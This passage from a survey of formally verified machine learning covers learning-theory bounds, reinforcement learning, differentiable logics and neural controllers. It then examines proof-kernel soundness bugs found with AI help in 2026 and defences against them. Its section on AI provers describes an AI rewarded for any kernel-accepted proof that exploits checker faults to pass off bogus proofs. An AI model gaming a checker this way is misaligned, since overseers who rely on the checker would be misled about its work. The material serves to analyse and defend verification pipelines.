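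$$\mu^n\big\{\omega \in \Omega^n : \mathrm{UD}_n(X(\omega_1), \dots, X(\omega_n)) \ge 2\mathfrak R_n + \varepsilon\big\} \le \exp\Big(\!-\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2b^2}\Big).$$

The sample space is $\Omega^n$, and the product measure $\mu^n$ makes the examples independent draws from one distribution. Whether real data are generated that way is an empirical question.

The proof first compares the sample with an imaginary second one. Swapping an example between the two doesn't change their joint distribution, so we can attach random signs to the differences and show that the expected largest gap is at most $2\mathfrak R_n$. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most $2b/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of independent variables with this property is rarely far from its average, which gives the exponential term.

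For linear predictors whose weights and inputs both have length at most 1, Sonoda and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples and $b = 1$, the theorem then implies that, with probability at least 95%, every predictor's average output on the sample is within about 0.045 of its expected output. A similar statement about losses requires a further inequality, which they list as future work.

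The bound can be useless for large networks. If a family can match every pattern of signs perfectly, its complexity is $b$, and the theorem limits the gap to slightly more than $2b$, which is no help because the gap can never exceed $2b$.

### What has to be in the library first

No sensible notion of length applies to every set of real numbers, so measure theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called events. Complements and countable unions of events are also events. The set of samples on which the largest gap exceeds $t$ is the union, over all $i$, of the sets on which the gap of $f_i$ exceeds $t$. If there are countably many functions, this union is an event. Real-valued weights have uncountably many settings, so the union over all of them may not be an event.

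The standard solution is to take the supremum over only the rational weights, which are countable. This gives the same value as the supremum over all weights if the network's output varies continuously with its weights. Sonoda and colleagues proved a version of this for separable weight spaces, which have a countable dense subset. They also had to prove that the expected loss varies continuously with the weights, which requires further conditions. They could not find all the conditions together in any standard text.

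Much of their other work was of this kind. Each algebraic step under an integral sign needed its own proof that the integral exists. They couldn't find a proof in Mathlib that the coordinates of a product space are independent, so they wrote one. An earlier Lean 3 proof that a program can learn a threshold on the real line from examples had the same problem, because textbooks assume without proof that the rule for picking the best threshold is measurable.

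Their survey of existing formalisations gives this picture of the main inequalities:

| Result | Isabelle/HOL | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, Chebyshev | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoeffding | yes | yes | yes, since 2025 |
| McDiarmid | yes, since 2023 | yes | not listed |
| Gaussian Lipschitz concentration | not listed | yes, since 2026 | not listed |

Isabelle had the basic inequalities by the late 2010s, and Lean and Rocq have been catching up. In Rocq, the work is split between IBM's FormalML and MathComp-Analysis, which adds classical axioms to Rocq's constructive logic.

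The foundations do affect the design of the libraries. Mathlib attaches the events to a type, so the space of samples is the type `Fin n → Ω`, which depends on the number $n$. Isabelle bundles a set, its events and their probabilities into one value, and forms the product over a set of $n$ indices. The sample size never has to appear in a type, so users can state the bound in simple type theory without any trick for encoding numbers in types.

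#### The finite case

With finitely many functions, the supremum is a maximum and the measurability problem disappears. MLCert, which Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart built in Coq in 2019, takes this route. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that a fixed network's training error falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its test error with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding this up over a set $H$ of networks shows that the bound holds for all of them, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once

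$$n \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

Weights on a computer are bit strings, so a network with a fixed number of weights has finitely many versions. Sonoda and colleagues object that a finite set excludes most modern model classes, but their objection relies on weights being real-valued, with infinitely many settings. The running example has nine parameters, so in 32-bit arithmetic it has at most $2^{288}$ versions, and about 40,500 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. The number of examples grows with the number of weights, and a network with a million weights would need about 4.4 billion. Bagnall and Stewart applied their theorem to small networks.

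#### Newer work in Lean

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalized a larger body of learning theory, including error rates for least-squares regression. People planned the proofs and AI agents wrote out the details. Zhang, Lee and Liu describe the development as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of code from earlier projects, including their own. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) adds five classical results, from the consistency of maximum likelihood to an error bound for the LASSO, a regression method that favours few non-zero weights. It is mainly of interest for showing which assumptions familiar theorems depend on, because Lean requires each assumption to appear as a named hypothesis of the step that uses it.

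### Learning to act

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for each move and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy picks an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximises expected total reward, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

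Value iteration finds the best policy by applying one operation over and over to a table $V$ of estimated values:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

If two tables differ by at most $d$ in every state, applying $T$ to both reduces that bound to $\gamma d$, where $\gamma < 1$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying $T$ therefore converges to the same table $V^*$ from any starting point.

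*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves this in Coq for finitely many states, along with the theorem that justifies policy iteration, a related method. It avoids most of the usual work with small error terms by turning Banach's theorem into a proof rule: if a closed property holds of some table and $T$ preserves it, the property also holds of $V^*$. It avoids matrices by treating transitions as functions from states to probability distributions and composing them directly. Its example is a turtle on a 5 × 5 grid that moves opposite to the chosen direction a quarter of the time. Once Coq has checked that the grid is a decision process, every theorem in the library applies to it.

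Isabelle has gone further towards usable solvers. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves that finite decision processes have an optimal policy. It uses Isabelle's vector types, which only work in finite dimension, so an extension to infinitely many states would need different types. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) goes on to verify optimised algorithms and run them on non-trivial problems. In one set-up, a fast unverified program computes a table $V$ and the verified program performs one last iteration in exact arithmetic. This is enough because

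$$\|V - V^*\| \le \|V - TV\| + \|TV - TV^*\| \le \|V - TV\| + \gamma\,\|V - V^*\|,$$

so $V$ is within $\|V - TV\|/(1 - \gamma)$ of the optimum, whoever computed it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a last step that changes no value by more than 0.001 puts every value within 0.01. The table is its own certificate.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) uses certificates in a similar way. It verifies an algorithm for decision processes whose states are combinations of many variables. An unverified outside solver does the linear programming, and a verified checker confirms the results.

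All of these assume that the probabilities are known. Q-learning doesn't need them, because it adjusts its estimates after each observed move. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1 when the observations come from a single run of the process, where each state depends on the last. Zhang also proved this for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy with a linear function. A common proof compares the algorithm with a differential equation, but Mathlib didn't support that easily, so Zhang used Robbins and Siegmund's theorem about random sequences. Neither result covers value estimates from a deep network, which most recent systems use.

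### Turning a specification into a training objective

Vehicle needs a differentiable logic to turn a specification into a training objective. Such a logic translates formulas into real-valued functions whose values training can increase. DL2 translates $f(x) \le 1$ as $-\max(f(x) - 1, 0)$, which is zero when the claim holds and negative otherwise. STL, another differentiable logic, translates it as $1 - f(x)$.

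*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) encodes six differentiable logics in Coq and checks which properties each one has. A logic is sound if every formula it scores as true is true and every formula it scores as false is false. It is idempotent if "$p$ and $p$" scores the same as $p$. Shadow-lifting means, roughly, that improving the score of one part of a conjunction improves the score of the whole, so training rewards partial progress.

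| Logic | Sound | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | no | yes | no |
| Product | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | without negation | no | yes | yes |
| STL | without negation | yes | no | yes |

Łukasiewicz logic fails because it can score a false statement as fully true. On its scale from 0 to 1, the false claim $3 \le 1$ scores 0.5. It scores "or" by adding the scores of the two claims, up to a maximum of 1, so "$3 \le 1$ or $3 \le 1$" scores 1, which means fully true. An earlier impossibility proof shows that no logic can have a "yes" in all of the last three columns.

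The formalisation revealed errors in published work, some of it by members of the same team. They had wrongly claimed, by analogy with the other logics, that Yager's logic is sound. They had also assumed without proof that their scores for comparisons stay between 0 and 1. The original argument that STL is shadow-lifting covered only one of two non-trivial cases. Affeldt and colleagues proved the other, which required adding L'Hôpital's rule to the library.

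They also gave the first soundness proof for any fragment of STL. The fragment had to exclude negation because STL gives $3 = 3$ the score 0 and negates by flipping the sign, so $3 = 3$ and its negation get the same score. The formal language also leaves out quantifiers. A sound translation does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### Random functions

Some programs sample functions rather than numbers, for instance when a statistical model treats an unknown curve as random. Ordinary measure theory handles this badly. Robert Aumann proved that no choice of events on the set of measurable functions from $\mathbb{R}$ to $\mathbb{R}$ makes evaluation, which takes $f$ and $x$ to $f(x)$, measurable. In categorical terms, measurable spaces are not cartesian closed (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017, *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*). This is a theorem about measurable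 spaces, so moving from Isabelle to Lean or to set theory doesn't help.

Heunen and colleagues replace measurable spaces with quasi-Borel spaces. Instead of saying which subsets of $X$ are events, one says which functions from $\mathbb{R}$ to $X$ count as random elements of $X$, with $\mathbb{R}$ as the source of randomness. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) lists the three conditions on this collection $M_X$:

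1. Every constant function is in $M_X$.
2. If $\alpha$ is in $M_X$ and $g : \mathbb{R} \to \mathbb{R}$ is measurable, then $\alpha \circ g$ is in $M_X$.
3. If one cuts $\mathbb{R}$ into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different member of $M_X$ on each, the result is in $M_X$.

The permitted functions from $X$ to $Y$ are those that turn random elements of $X$ into random elements of $Y$. These functions form a quasi-Borel space themselves, and the map that applies a function to an argument is also permitted. *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) explains that integrals reduce to ordinary ones. For example, a line through the origin with a random slope $r$, uniform between 0 and 1, is given by the random element $\alpha(r) = (x \mapsto rx)$. Its expected height at $x = 2$ is $\int_0^1 2r\,dr = 1$.

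Michikazu Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Tetsuya Sato formalized quasi-Borel spaces in Isabelle/HOL, and their work has been in Isabelle's public archive since 2022. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises the idea on paper, allowing other sources of randomness and dropping the third condition. Most claims about neural networks don't need either kind of space. A network with random weights is a random function, but it has finitely many weights, so one can put the probability measure on $\mathbb{R}^d$ instead of on a space of functions.

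### Controllers and physical motion

A car's controller makes a decision every fraction of a second, and in between the car moves according to differential equations. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for systems that combine the two. Its programs can assign values, test conditions, choose between alternatives, repeat, and follow a differential equation for any length of time. The formula $[\alpha]\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$.

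Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use cruise control as their example, with one car following another as in Komendantskaya's. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the speed at which it closes, and $a$ the acceleration that the controller picks. With these signs, the safety claim is

$$\mathrm{init} \to \big[\big(\mathrm{ctrl};\ c := 0;\ \{p' = -v,\ v' = a,\ c' = 1 \ \&\ c \le T\}\big)^{*}\big]\ p > 0 .$$

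The clock $c$ makes the controller act at least every $T$ seconds, and the star repeats the loop any number of times, so the claim covers runs of any length. The controller is an envelope, a set of permitted actions that always includes full braking, $a = -B$, and includes other accelerations only when the gap and the speed meet certain conditions.

Proofs in dL don't need to solve the equations. Under full braking, the quantity $2Bp - v^2$ has derivative

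$$2B \cdot (-v) - 2v \cdot (-B) = 0 ,$$

so if it is positive when braking starts, it stays positive, and then $p$ must be positive too. The remaining task is to show that the envelope never permits an action after which braking would come too late.

#### Is the logic itself sound?

KeYmaera X, the proof assistant for dL, has a core of about 1,700 lines. The core is small because it stores axioms as plain formulas and has a single rule for substituting into them. Under one axiom, $p(x)$ holds after setting $x$ to $f$ exactly when $p(f)$ holds. Careless substitution could turn this into "$x = 1$ holds after setting $x$ to 1 exactly when $x = 1$ already held", which is false, so the core has to detect such substitutions.

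Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues formalized the soundness proof for differential dynamic logic in both Isabelle/HOL and Coq (*Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, 2017). They found a bug in how KeYmaera X renamed variables, which its developers have since fixed.

The two versions allow an unusually direct comparison of Isabelle and Coq. In the Isabelle version, each formula uses variables from a fixed finite set, whose size is encoded as a type, because the analysis library works with finite-dimensional vectors. The Coq version has infinitely many variables. It also includes the number of a function's arguments in the function's type, which saves a check but makes some operations cumbersome.

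The largest difference between the Isabelle and Coq versions arose because Isabelle's library contained the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives conditions for a differential equation to have exactly one solution, and the Coq library Coquelicot did not. The Coq version therefore proves only one direction of the axiom for adding an equation to a system, although nothing in Coq's logic rules out proving the other.

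#### Neural controllers

A neural network used in place of the envelope might not stay inside it. Teuber and colleagues use an existing tool to turn the proved envelope into a formula $\zeta_c$ that relates the current state to the permitted actions. They must then show that the network's output satisfies $\zeta_c$ in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. They prove that if a sound verifier confirms this, the safety claim holds for unlimited time with the network in the loop. As with Vehicle, the physics and the weights stay in separate proofs.

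According to Teuber and colleagues, Vehicle can only import linear properties in a restricted form, but physical systems produce conditions with terms like $v^2$. Their tool N³V approximates these conditions with linear pieces and passes the result to a linear verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, N³V checks the original condition exactly on the region where it was found, since a ReLU network is linear there.

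They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLU units. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the eight networks are safe, and proving this took 21 and 17 minutes. The other six are unsafe, and for one of them N³V listed 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The analysis ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending also found failures in the two networks that are safe when it flies level.

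The counterexamples are easier to trust than the two safety results. N³V relies on several unverified solvers, no kernel checks their answers, and the theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers.

#### A special logic or a general one?

dL makes a proof about a moving car short, because its rules are about motion. It can't state the generalisation bound, which quantifies over probability measures. A general foundation can state both, and can also state and prove that dL is sound. That makes it possible to combine them. *KeYmaera X Verification* reports that an extension of the Isabelle formalisation has checked proofs exported from KeYmaera X for real system models. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a chain that starts with a safety proof in KeYmaera X, uses Isabelle for the interval arithmetic and CakeML for the machine code, and ends in a small ground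 robot. For a controller whose safety depends on differential equations, this seems better than either kind of system alone, though it requires someone to maintain the links.

Other projects handle physical systems within general-purpose proof assistants. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind in Isabelle/HOL and two new Lean projects. CORALean is based on the reachability tool CORA, and SHSLib is for systems that mix motion with randomness. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites dLean, which brings dL's substitution rule to Lean.

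Randomness matters here because a controller can perform well on average without being guaranteed safe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe from a large part of its possible states, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

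## How well do proof kernels withstand proofs written by AI?

A safety proof for a car, or a proof of a bound on a learned function, is only as reliable as the kernel that accepted it. A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Proof assistants have always had a few such bugs, but for decades they did little harm. Someone verifying a controller isn't looking for kernel bugs and would trigger one only by accidentally using an unusual combination of features. They would also have a good chance of noticing, because a soundness bug usually produces a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

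An AI system can make thousands of attempts at a proof overnight. If its developers reward it for every proof the kernel accepts, it gets the same reward for a bogus proof that passes as for a genuine one. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a typical arrangement, in which AI systems prove cryptographic code correct in Lean. They reason that because the Lean kernel checks every proof, AI output can't compromise soundness, which holds if the kernel itself has no soundness bugs.

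A small calculation shows why rare bugs start to matter. Let $g$ be the chance that one attempt yields a genuine proof, and $q$ the chance that it yields a bogus proof that the checker accepts. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that it ends up with a bogus proof is

$$\frac{q}{g + q}.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a million. For an easy lemma with $g = 1/2$, about one accepted proof in 500,000 would be bogus, which is negligible. For a famous open problem, $g$ might be one in ten million, and then ten out of eleven accepted proofs would be bogus. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the checker has to be most reliable on the hard theorems for which people most want an AI's help.

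The current size of $q$ is unclear. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, and he calls the worry about sneaky agents theoretical. But he also reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel, in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

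### The faults of 2026

In March, Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautions that the expert hints for the two systems were unequal, so the results can't be used to rank them. Some of the Rocq faults were in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that decides whether a recursive function always terminates. Lean's kernel has no guard checker because Lean rewrites recursive functions before they reach the kernel. The rewritten functions use what the Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* calls recursors, general-purpose functions that come with each inductive type.

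Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect people who used the comparator, which rebuilds a proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted one.

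The next fault was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had worked on self-verification in HOL4 with Fallenstein, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

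Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the Lean developers had a fix an hour later. They traced the problem to two unrelated faults, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel lacked a check in its code for nested inductive types. nanoda had that check but lacked another in its code for projections, which pick a field out of a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggests that both faults surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

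In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more faults that he had found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The third was in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The kernel relies on this runtime. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repairs. The release also requires a newer version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large whole numbers, because bugs in older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results.

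| Fixed in 2026 | Component at fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel: check on opaque definitions, which it never unfolds | Comparator users unaffected |
| 28 July | Kernel: nested inductive types | nanoda did not have this fault, Lean4Lean did |
| 21 August | Kernel: record of which expressions it has found equal | nanoda rejected the bad proofs |
| 21 August | Kernel: test for whether a term is a proposition | nanoda accepted the bad proof, Lean4Lean probably would not have |
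| 21 August | Runtime: count of references to an object | nanoda unaffected |
| 14 September | Compiled code of a string function | Matters only if a proof relies on compiled evaluation |

The table leaves out some lesser-known repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. Five repair definite soundness bugs and one repairs a possible bug. Two of the five definite bugs could affect proofs checked with the comparator.

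The string fault is a different kind of problem, because the kernel was working correctly. The security company Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A function that cuts pieces out of strings gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. A proof that takes the compiled answer as an axiom can therefore contain a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with the 13 million lines in Anthropic's genuine formalisation.

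The bogus proof was detectable from its list of axioms, which contained the three standard ones plus a fourth that `native_decide` had added. Anyone checking a proof from an AI could reject any axiom added this way, but would then lose the fast way to check network certificates in Lean.

Selsam's three faults matter for unreviewed AI proofs, which the Lean Language Reference treats as potentially malicious. The Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that all three need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources, so they should not alarm people who check only their own work.

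### Should inductive types be in the kernel?

Paulson responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. Systems based on higher-order logic define inductive types inside the logic, while those based on dependent type theory build them into the kernel. So a mistake in handling inductive types is a kernel fault in Lean or Rocq, but usually not in Isabelle/HOL.

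The natural numbers show the difference. In higher-order logic, one can start from any infinite type with an element $z$ and a one-to-one function $s$ that never returns $z$. The natural numbers are then the elements that belong to every set containing $z$ and closed under $s$:

$$N = \bigcap\,\{X : z \in X \;\wedge\; \forall x \in X.\ s(x) \in X\}.$$

Induction is a theorem about this set. If a property holds for $z$, and $s$ preserves it, then the elements with the property form one of the sets $X$, so every member of $N$ has it. Isabelle's software for inductive types builds such definitions and proofs automatically, and the kernel checks each step. If that software has a bug and states the wrong induction principle, the proof fails and the user gets an error message.

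In Lean the user declares a type with two constructors, zero and succ. The kernel responds by generating the recursor, which has the type

$$C(0) \to \big(\forall n.\ C(n) \to C(\mathrm{succ}\,n)\big) \to \forall n.\ C(n),$$

and two computation rules that say what it returns for zero and for succ. Nobody proves these. The kernel adds them as new rules of the logic, so if the generating code is wrong, the logic is wrong. The code is simple enough for natural numbers, but it also has to handle types with parameters, types in several universes, types that refer to one another, and nested types such as trees whose nodes contain lists of trees.

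The 2026 faults partly support Paulson. The release notes for 10 and 21 August describe seven definite soundness bugs outside the runtime. Two involve nested inductive types. Three involve universe levels, definitional equality and the test for propositions, all parts of dependent type theory that higher-order logic doesn't need. The remaining two, in opaque definitions and the module system, are bookkeeping errors that could occur in almost any kernel. So the broader version of his argument, that a richer logic creates more opportunities for kernel bugs, fits these faults better than the narrow version about inductive types.

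Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, as Paulson acknowledges. One from 2025 was outside the kernel. An older one was in the check for circular definitions, which Isabelle has to reject. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that this check missed circles that passed through type definitions. Popescu explained on the Isabelle mailing list that the repaired check also follows dependencies through types. Moving inductive types out of the kernel therefore shifts some of the burden of ensuring soundness to the rules for definitions, which the user still has to trust.

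The number of soundness bugs found in a prover depends partly on how many people have looked for them. An anonymous Hacker News commenter claims that Lean has had more soundness bugs than any other prover and blames its advanced features. But OpenAI and Anthropic use Lean for their most publicised proofs, and OpenAI has used its internal models to search Lean's kernel for faults. Claude Opus 4.6 found none there in March, but by August other models had found several, some of which were probably already present then. Nobody has reported a search of Isabelle or HOL Light with the same models and comparable effort, so the counts can't show which design has fewer faults left.

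Commenters replying to Paulson give a reason for having inductive types in the kernel. Lean and Rocq evaluate recursive functions while checking proofs, so their kernels need built-in rules for such functions. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation, which is a serious drawback for checking large network certificates. Another commenter would start with a simple logic and add fast evaluation as a verified extension of the kernel, as Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, does.

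### Small kernels

HOL Light's kernel is a single file of about 500 lines, according to one Hacker News commenter, while Lean's fills a directory of C++ files. Sozeau counted about 30,000 lines in Coq's kernel, including its virtual machine. A person can read 500 lines carefully in an afternoon, but nobody reads 30,000 lines that closely.

A checker's size depends on both its foundation and how much work it does for the user. Metamath and Mizar both use set theory, but their checkers differ greatly. A Metamath proof names every axiom or earlier theorem it uses, and the checker only substitutes expressions for variables and compares the results. Even the axioms of set theory are part of its input. Programmers have written complete Metamath checkers in a few hundred lines of code.

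A Mizar proof leaves out more steps. Its author writes that a statement follows from certain earlier ones, and the checker has to fill in the steps between them, using built-in rules for types, equality and arithmetic. All the code that does this is part of the trusted base. When Mario Carneiro reimplemented Mizar's checker in Rust, he found four soundness bugs in the original, though no article in Mizar's library depended on them.

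Counting the kernel's lines can also mislead. The August fault was in the runtime underneath the kernel, so it would have threatened a Lean checker of any length. HOL Light similarly depends on the OCaml system that compiles and runs it.

### Asking a second checker

Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof to a file and running several independent checkers on it. The usual justification is that different programs are unlikely to share a bug, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the same reason to reassure readers. This is roughly right for accidental errors. If two checkers have independent faults and wrongly accept a random proof with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both accept it with probability $p_1 p_2$.

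The faults are not fully independent, though. In August, nanoda accepted the same bad proof as Lean's kernel because both made the same mistake in testing for propositions. Lean4Lean shared the Collatz fault because Carneiro had modelled its handling of inductive types on the official kernel's. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules tend to make the same mistakes, and some copy from each other.

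Even when no two checkers share a fault, adding a checker makes a deliberate attack harder but doesn't multiply the difficulty the way it multiplies the odds against an accident. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit separate bugs in separate checkers, and the Collatz disproof did. An attacker who needs effort $c_1$ to find a fault in one checker and $c_2$ to find one in another needs roughly $c_1 + c_2$ to fool both. Old versions, such as the week-old copy of nanoda, also help the attacker, since anyone can look up the bugs that later versions fixed.

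After July, the Lean community set out to increase the number of checkers. Breitner reports that the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of programs for checking Lean proofs, had 36 entries by December. The developers are also simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, had passed checkers that community members built.

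The comparator guards instead against Lean source files containing malicious programs, which could run while Lean processes the file and tamper with the kernel's surroundings. It passes on only the exported proof, which contains no programs, so the fault of 22 July did not affect it. It does not protect against a fault in the rules that the kernel applies to the exported proof, such as the Collatz fault, unless the user also runs a checker without that fault.

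Several of the newest defences are inside Lean's kernel. It used to generate recursors and install them without rechecking them. Since August it type-checks each one and confirms that its computation rules return results of the right type. It also does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes, which keeps it within the range where its arithmetic library is most used. Neither change affects ordinary proofs.

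### Translating inductive types into simpler ones

Lean could instead stop asking its kernel to handle complicated inductive types at all. Take a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. Its constructor is

$$\mathrm{node} : \mathrm{List}\,\mathrm{Tree} \to \mathrm{Tree},$$

which is nested because Tree appears inside List. One can first replace the list with a new type, Trees, that has its own constructors for the empty list and for adding a tree to the front. Tree and Trees now refer to each other, so they are mutual rather than nested. The next step merges them into one family $T$ that takes a truth value, with $T(\mathrm{false})$ for single trees and $T(\mathrm{true})$ for lists of trees:

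$$\mathrm{node} : T(\mathrm{true}) \to T(\mathrm{false}), \qquad \mathrm{nil} : T(\mathrm{true}), \qquad \mathrm{cons} : T(\mathrm{false}) \to T(\mathrm{true}) \to T(\mathrm{true}).$$

A kernel that supports only single families can check this definition. Software outside the kernel could do the translation and then prove that Trees behaves like the ordinary type of lists. If the software made a mistake, the proof would fail, as it would in higher-order logic.

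According to *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, Lean's current kernel supports mutual types directly and checks nested types by temporarily translating them into mutual ones. The Collatz fault was in this translation. In the discussion with Carneiro and Paz, Arthur Adjedj recalled that Lean 3 had kept both kinds of type out of the kernel by translating them into families like $T$. Teaching slides by Broekhoff (2025) list several kernel extensions among the changes that came with Lean 4. If Adjedj is right, a kernel for dependent type theory does not need the code that failed in July.

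In *Inductive constructions*, Johnson (2022) rebuilt all the inductive types in one of Lean's core files from just three: the false proposition, the natural numbers and dependent pairs. He asked why the kernel needed general rules for inductive types at all. Yaël Dillies replied, half joking, that set theorists would need only one inductive type, the type of sets that Werner used to interpret ZFC.

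The obstacle is definitional equality. When the kernel handles a type directly, the equations for its recursor hold by computation. After translation, some may hold only as theorems, and every proof that relied on the kernel to settle them would need an extra step. Participants in the 2024 discussion considered processing the translated types further to restore the original computation rules, but that processing would have to be trusted or checked, which brings back part of the problem.

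### Checkers with soundness proofs

One can also prove that a checker is correct. A full proof must show that the checker's algorithm accepts only what the foundation's rules allow, that those rules prove nothing false, and that the program running on the machine does what the algorithm says. The second part always needs an assumption from outside the foundation, because of Gödel's limit on self-verification.

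In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) cover all three parts for higher-order logic. Candle is a clone of HOL Light that accepts the same variety of OCaml syntax. They proved in HOL4 that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. A bug in Candle's parser, compiler or memory management could not produce a false theorem, so they would have found a fault like the one in Lean's runtime during the proof.

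The theorem has assumptions. "Valid" means true in the interpretation that treats types as sets, so the proof assumes a universe of sets large enough to contain that interpretation. The formal description of the processor must match the real one, and the operating system must deliver input and output as described. HOL4 must also not have accepted a flawed correctness proof. This last assumption is easier to accept than trusting a checker on every new AI-written proof, because experts can study and recheck a single fixed proof for years.

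MetaRocq, the current name of the MetaCoq project that Sozeau described, uses Rocq to do something similar for Rocq itself. It includes a type checker proved to accept a term only if the formal rules give it a type. The proof assumes that computation with well-typed terms always terminates. This can't be proved in Rocq because it would imply that the rules are consistent. The proof also takes the guard check on recursive functions as given, although Stérin's experiment found faults in that part of Rocq. The verified checker is a separate program, so its theorem doesn't cover the OCaml kernel that people use every day.

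One advantage of Lean4Lean is that Carneiro wrote it in Lean, where he can reason about its code. In 2024 he described the proof of its correctness as work in progress. Two years later, the Collatz fault confirmed that the part for inductive types was still unproved, since nobody could have correctly proved it with the fault in place. For now, Lean4Lean is best treated as another independent checker.

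Breitner wrote con-leche in the second half of 2026 because of the spate of kernel bugs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions. If con-leche accepts everything Lean's rules allow, Gödel's limit means the guarantee must either rest on a theory stronger than Lean's or cover only whether con-leche follows those rules. Someone also has to compile and run the checker, and most compilers, unlike Candle's, have no correctness proof.

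### A proof that nobody had read

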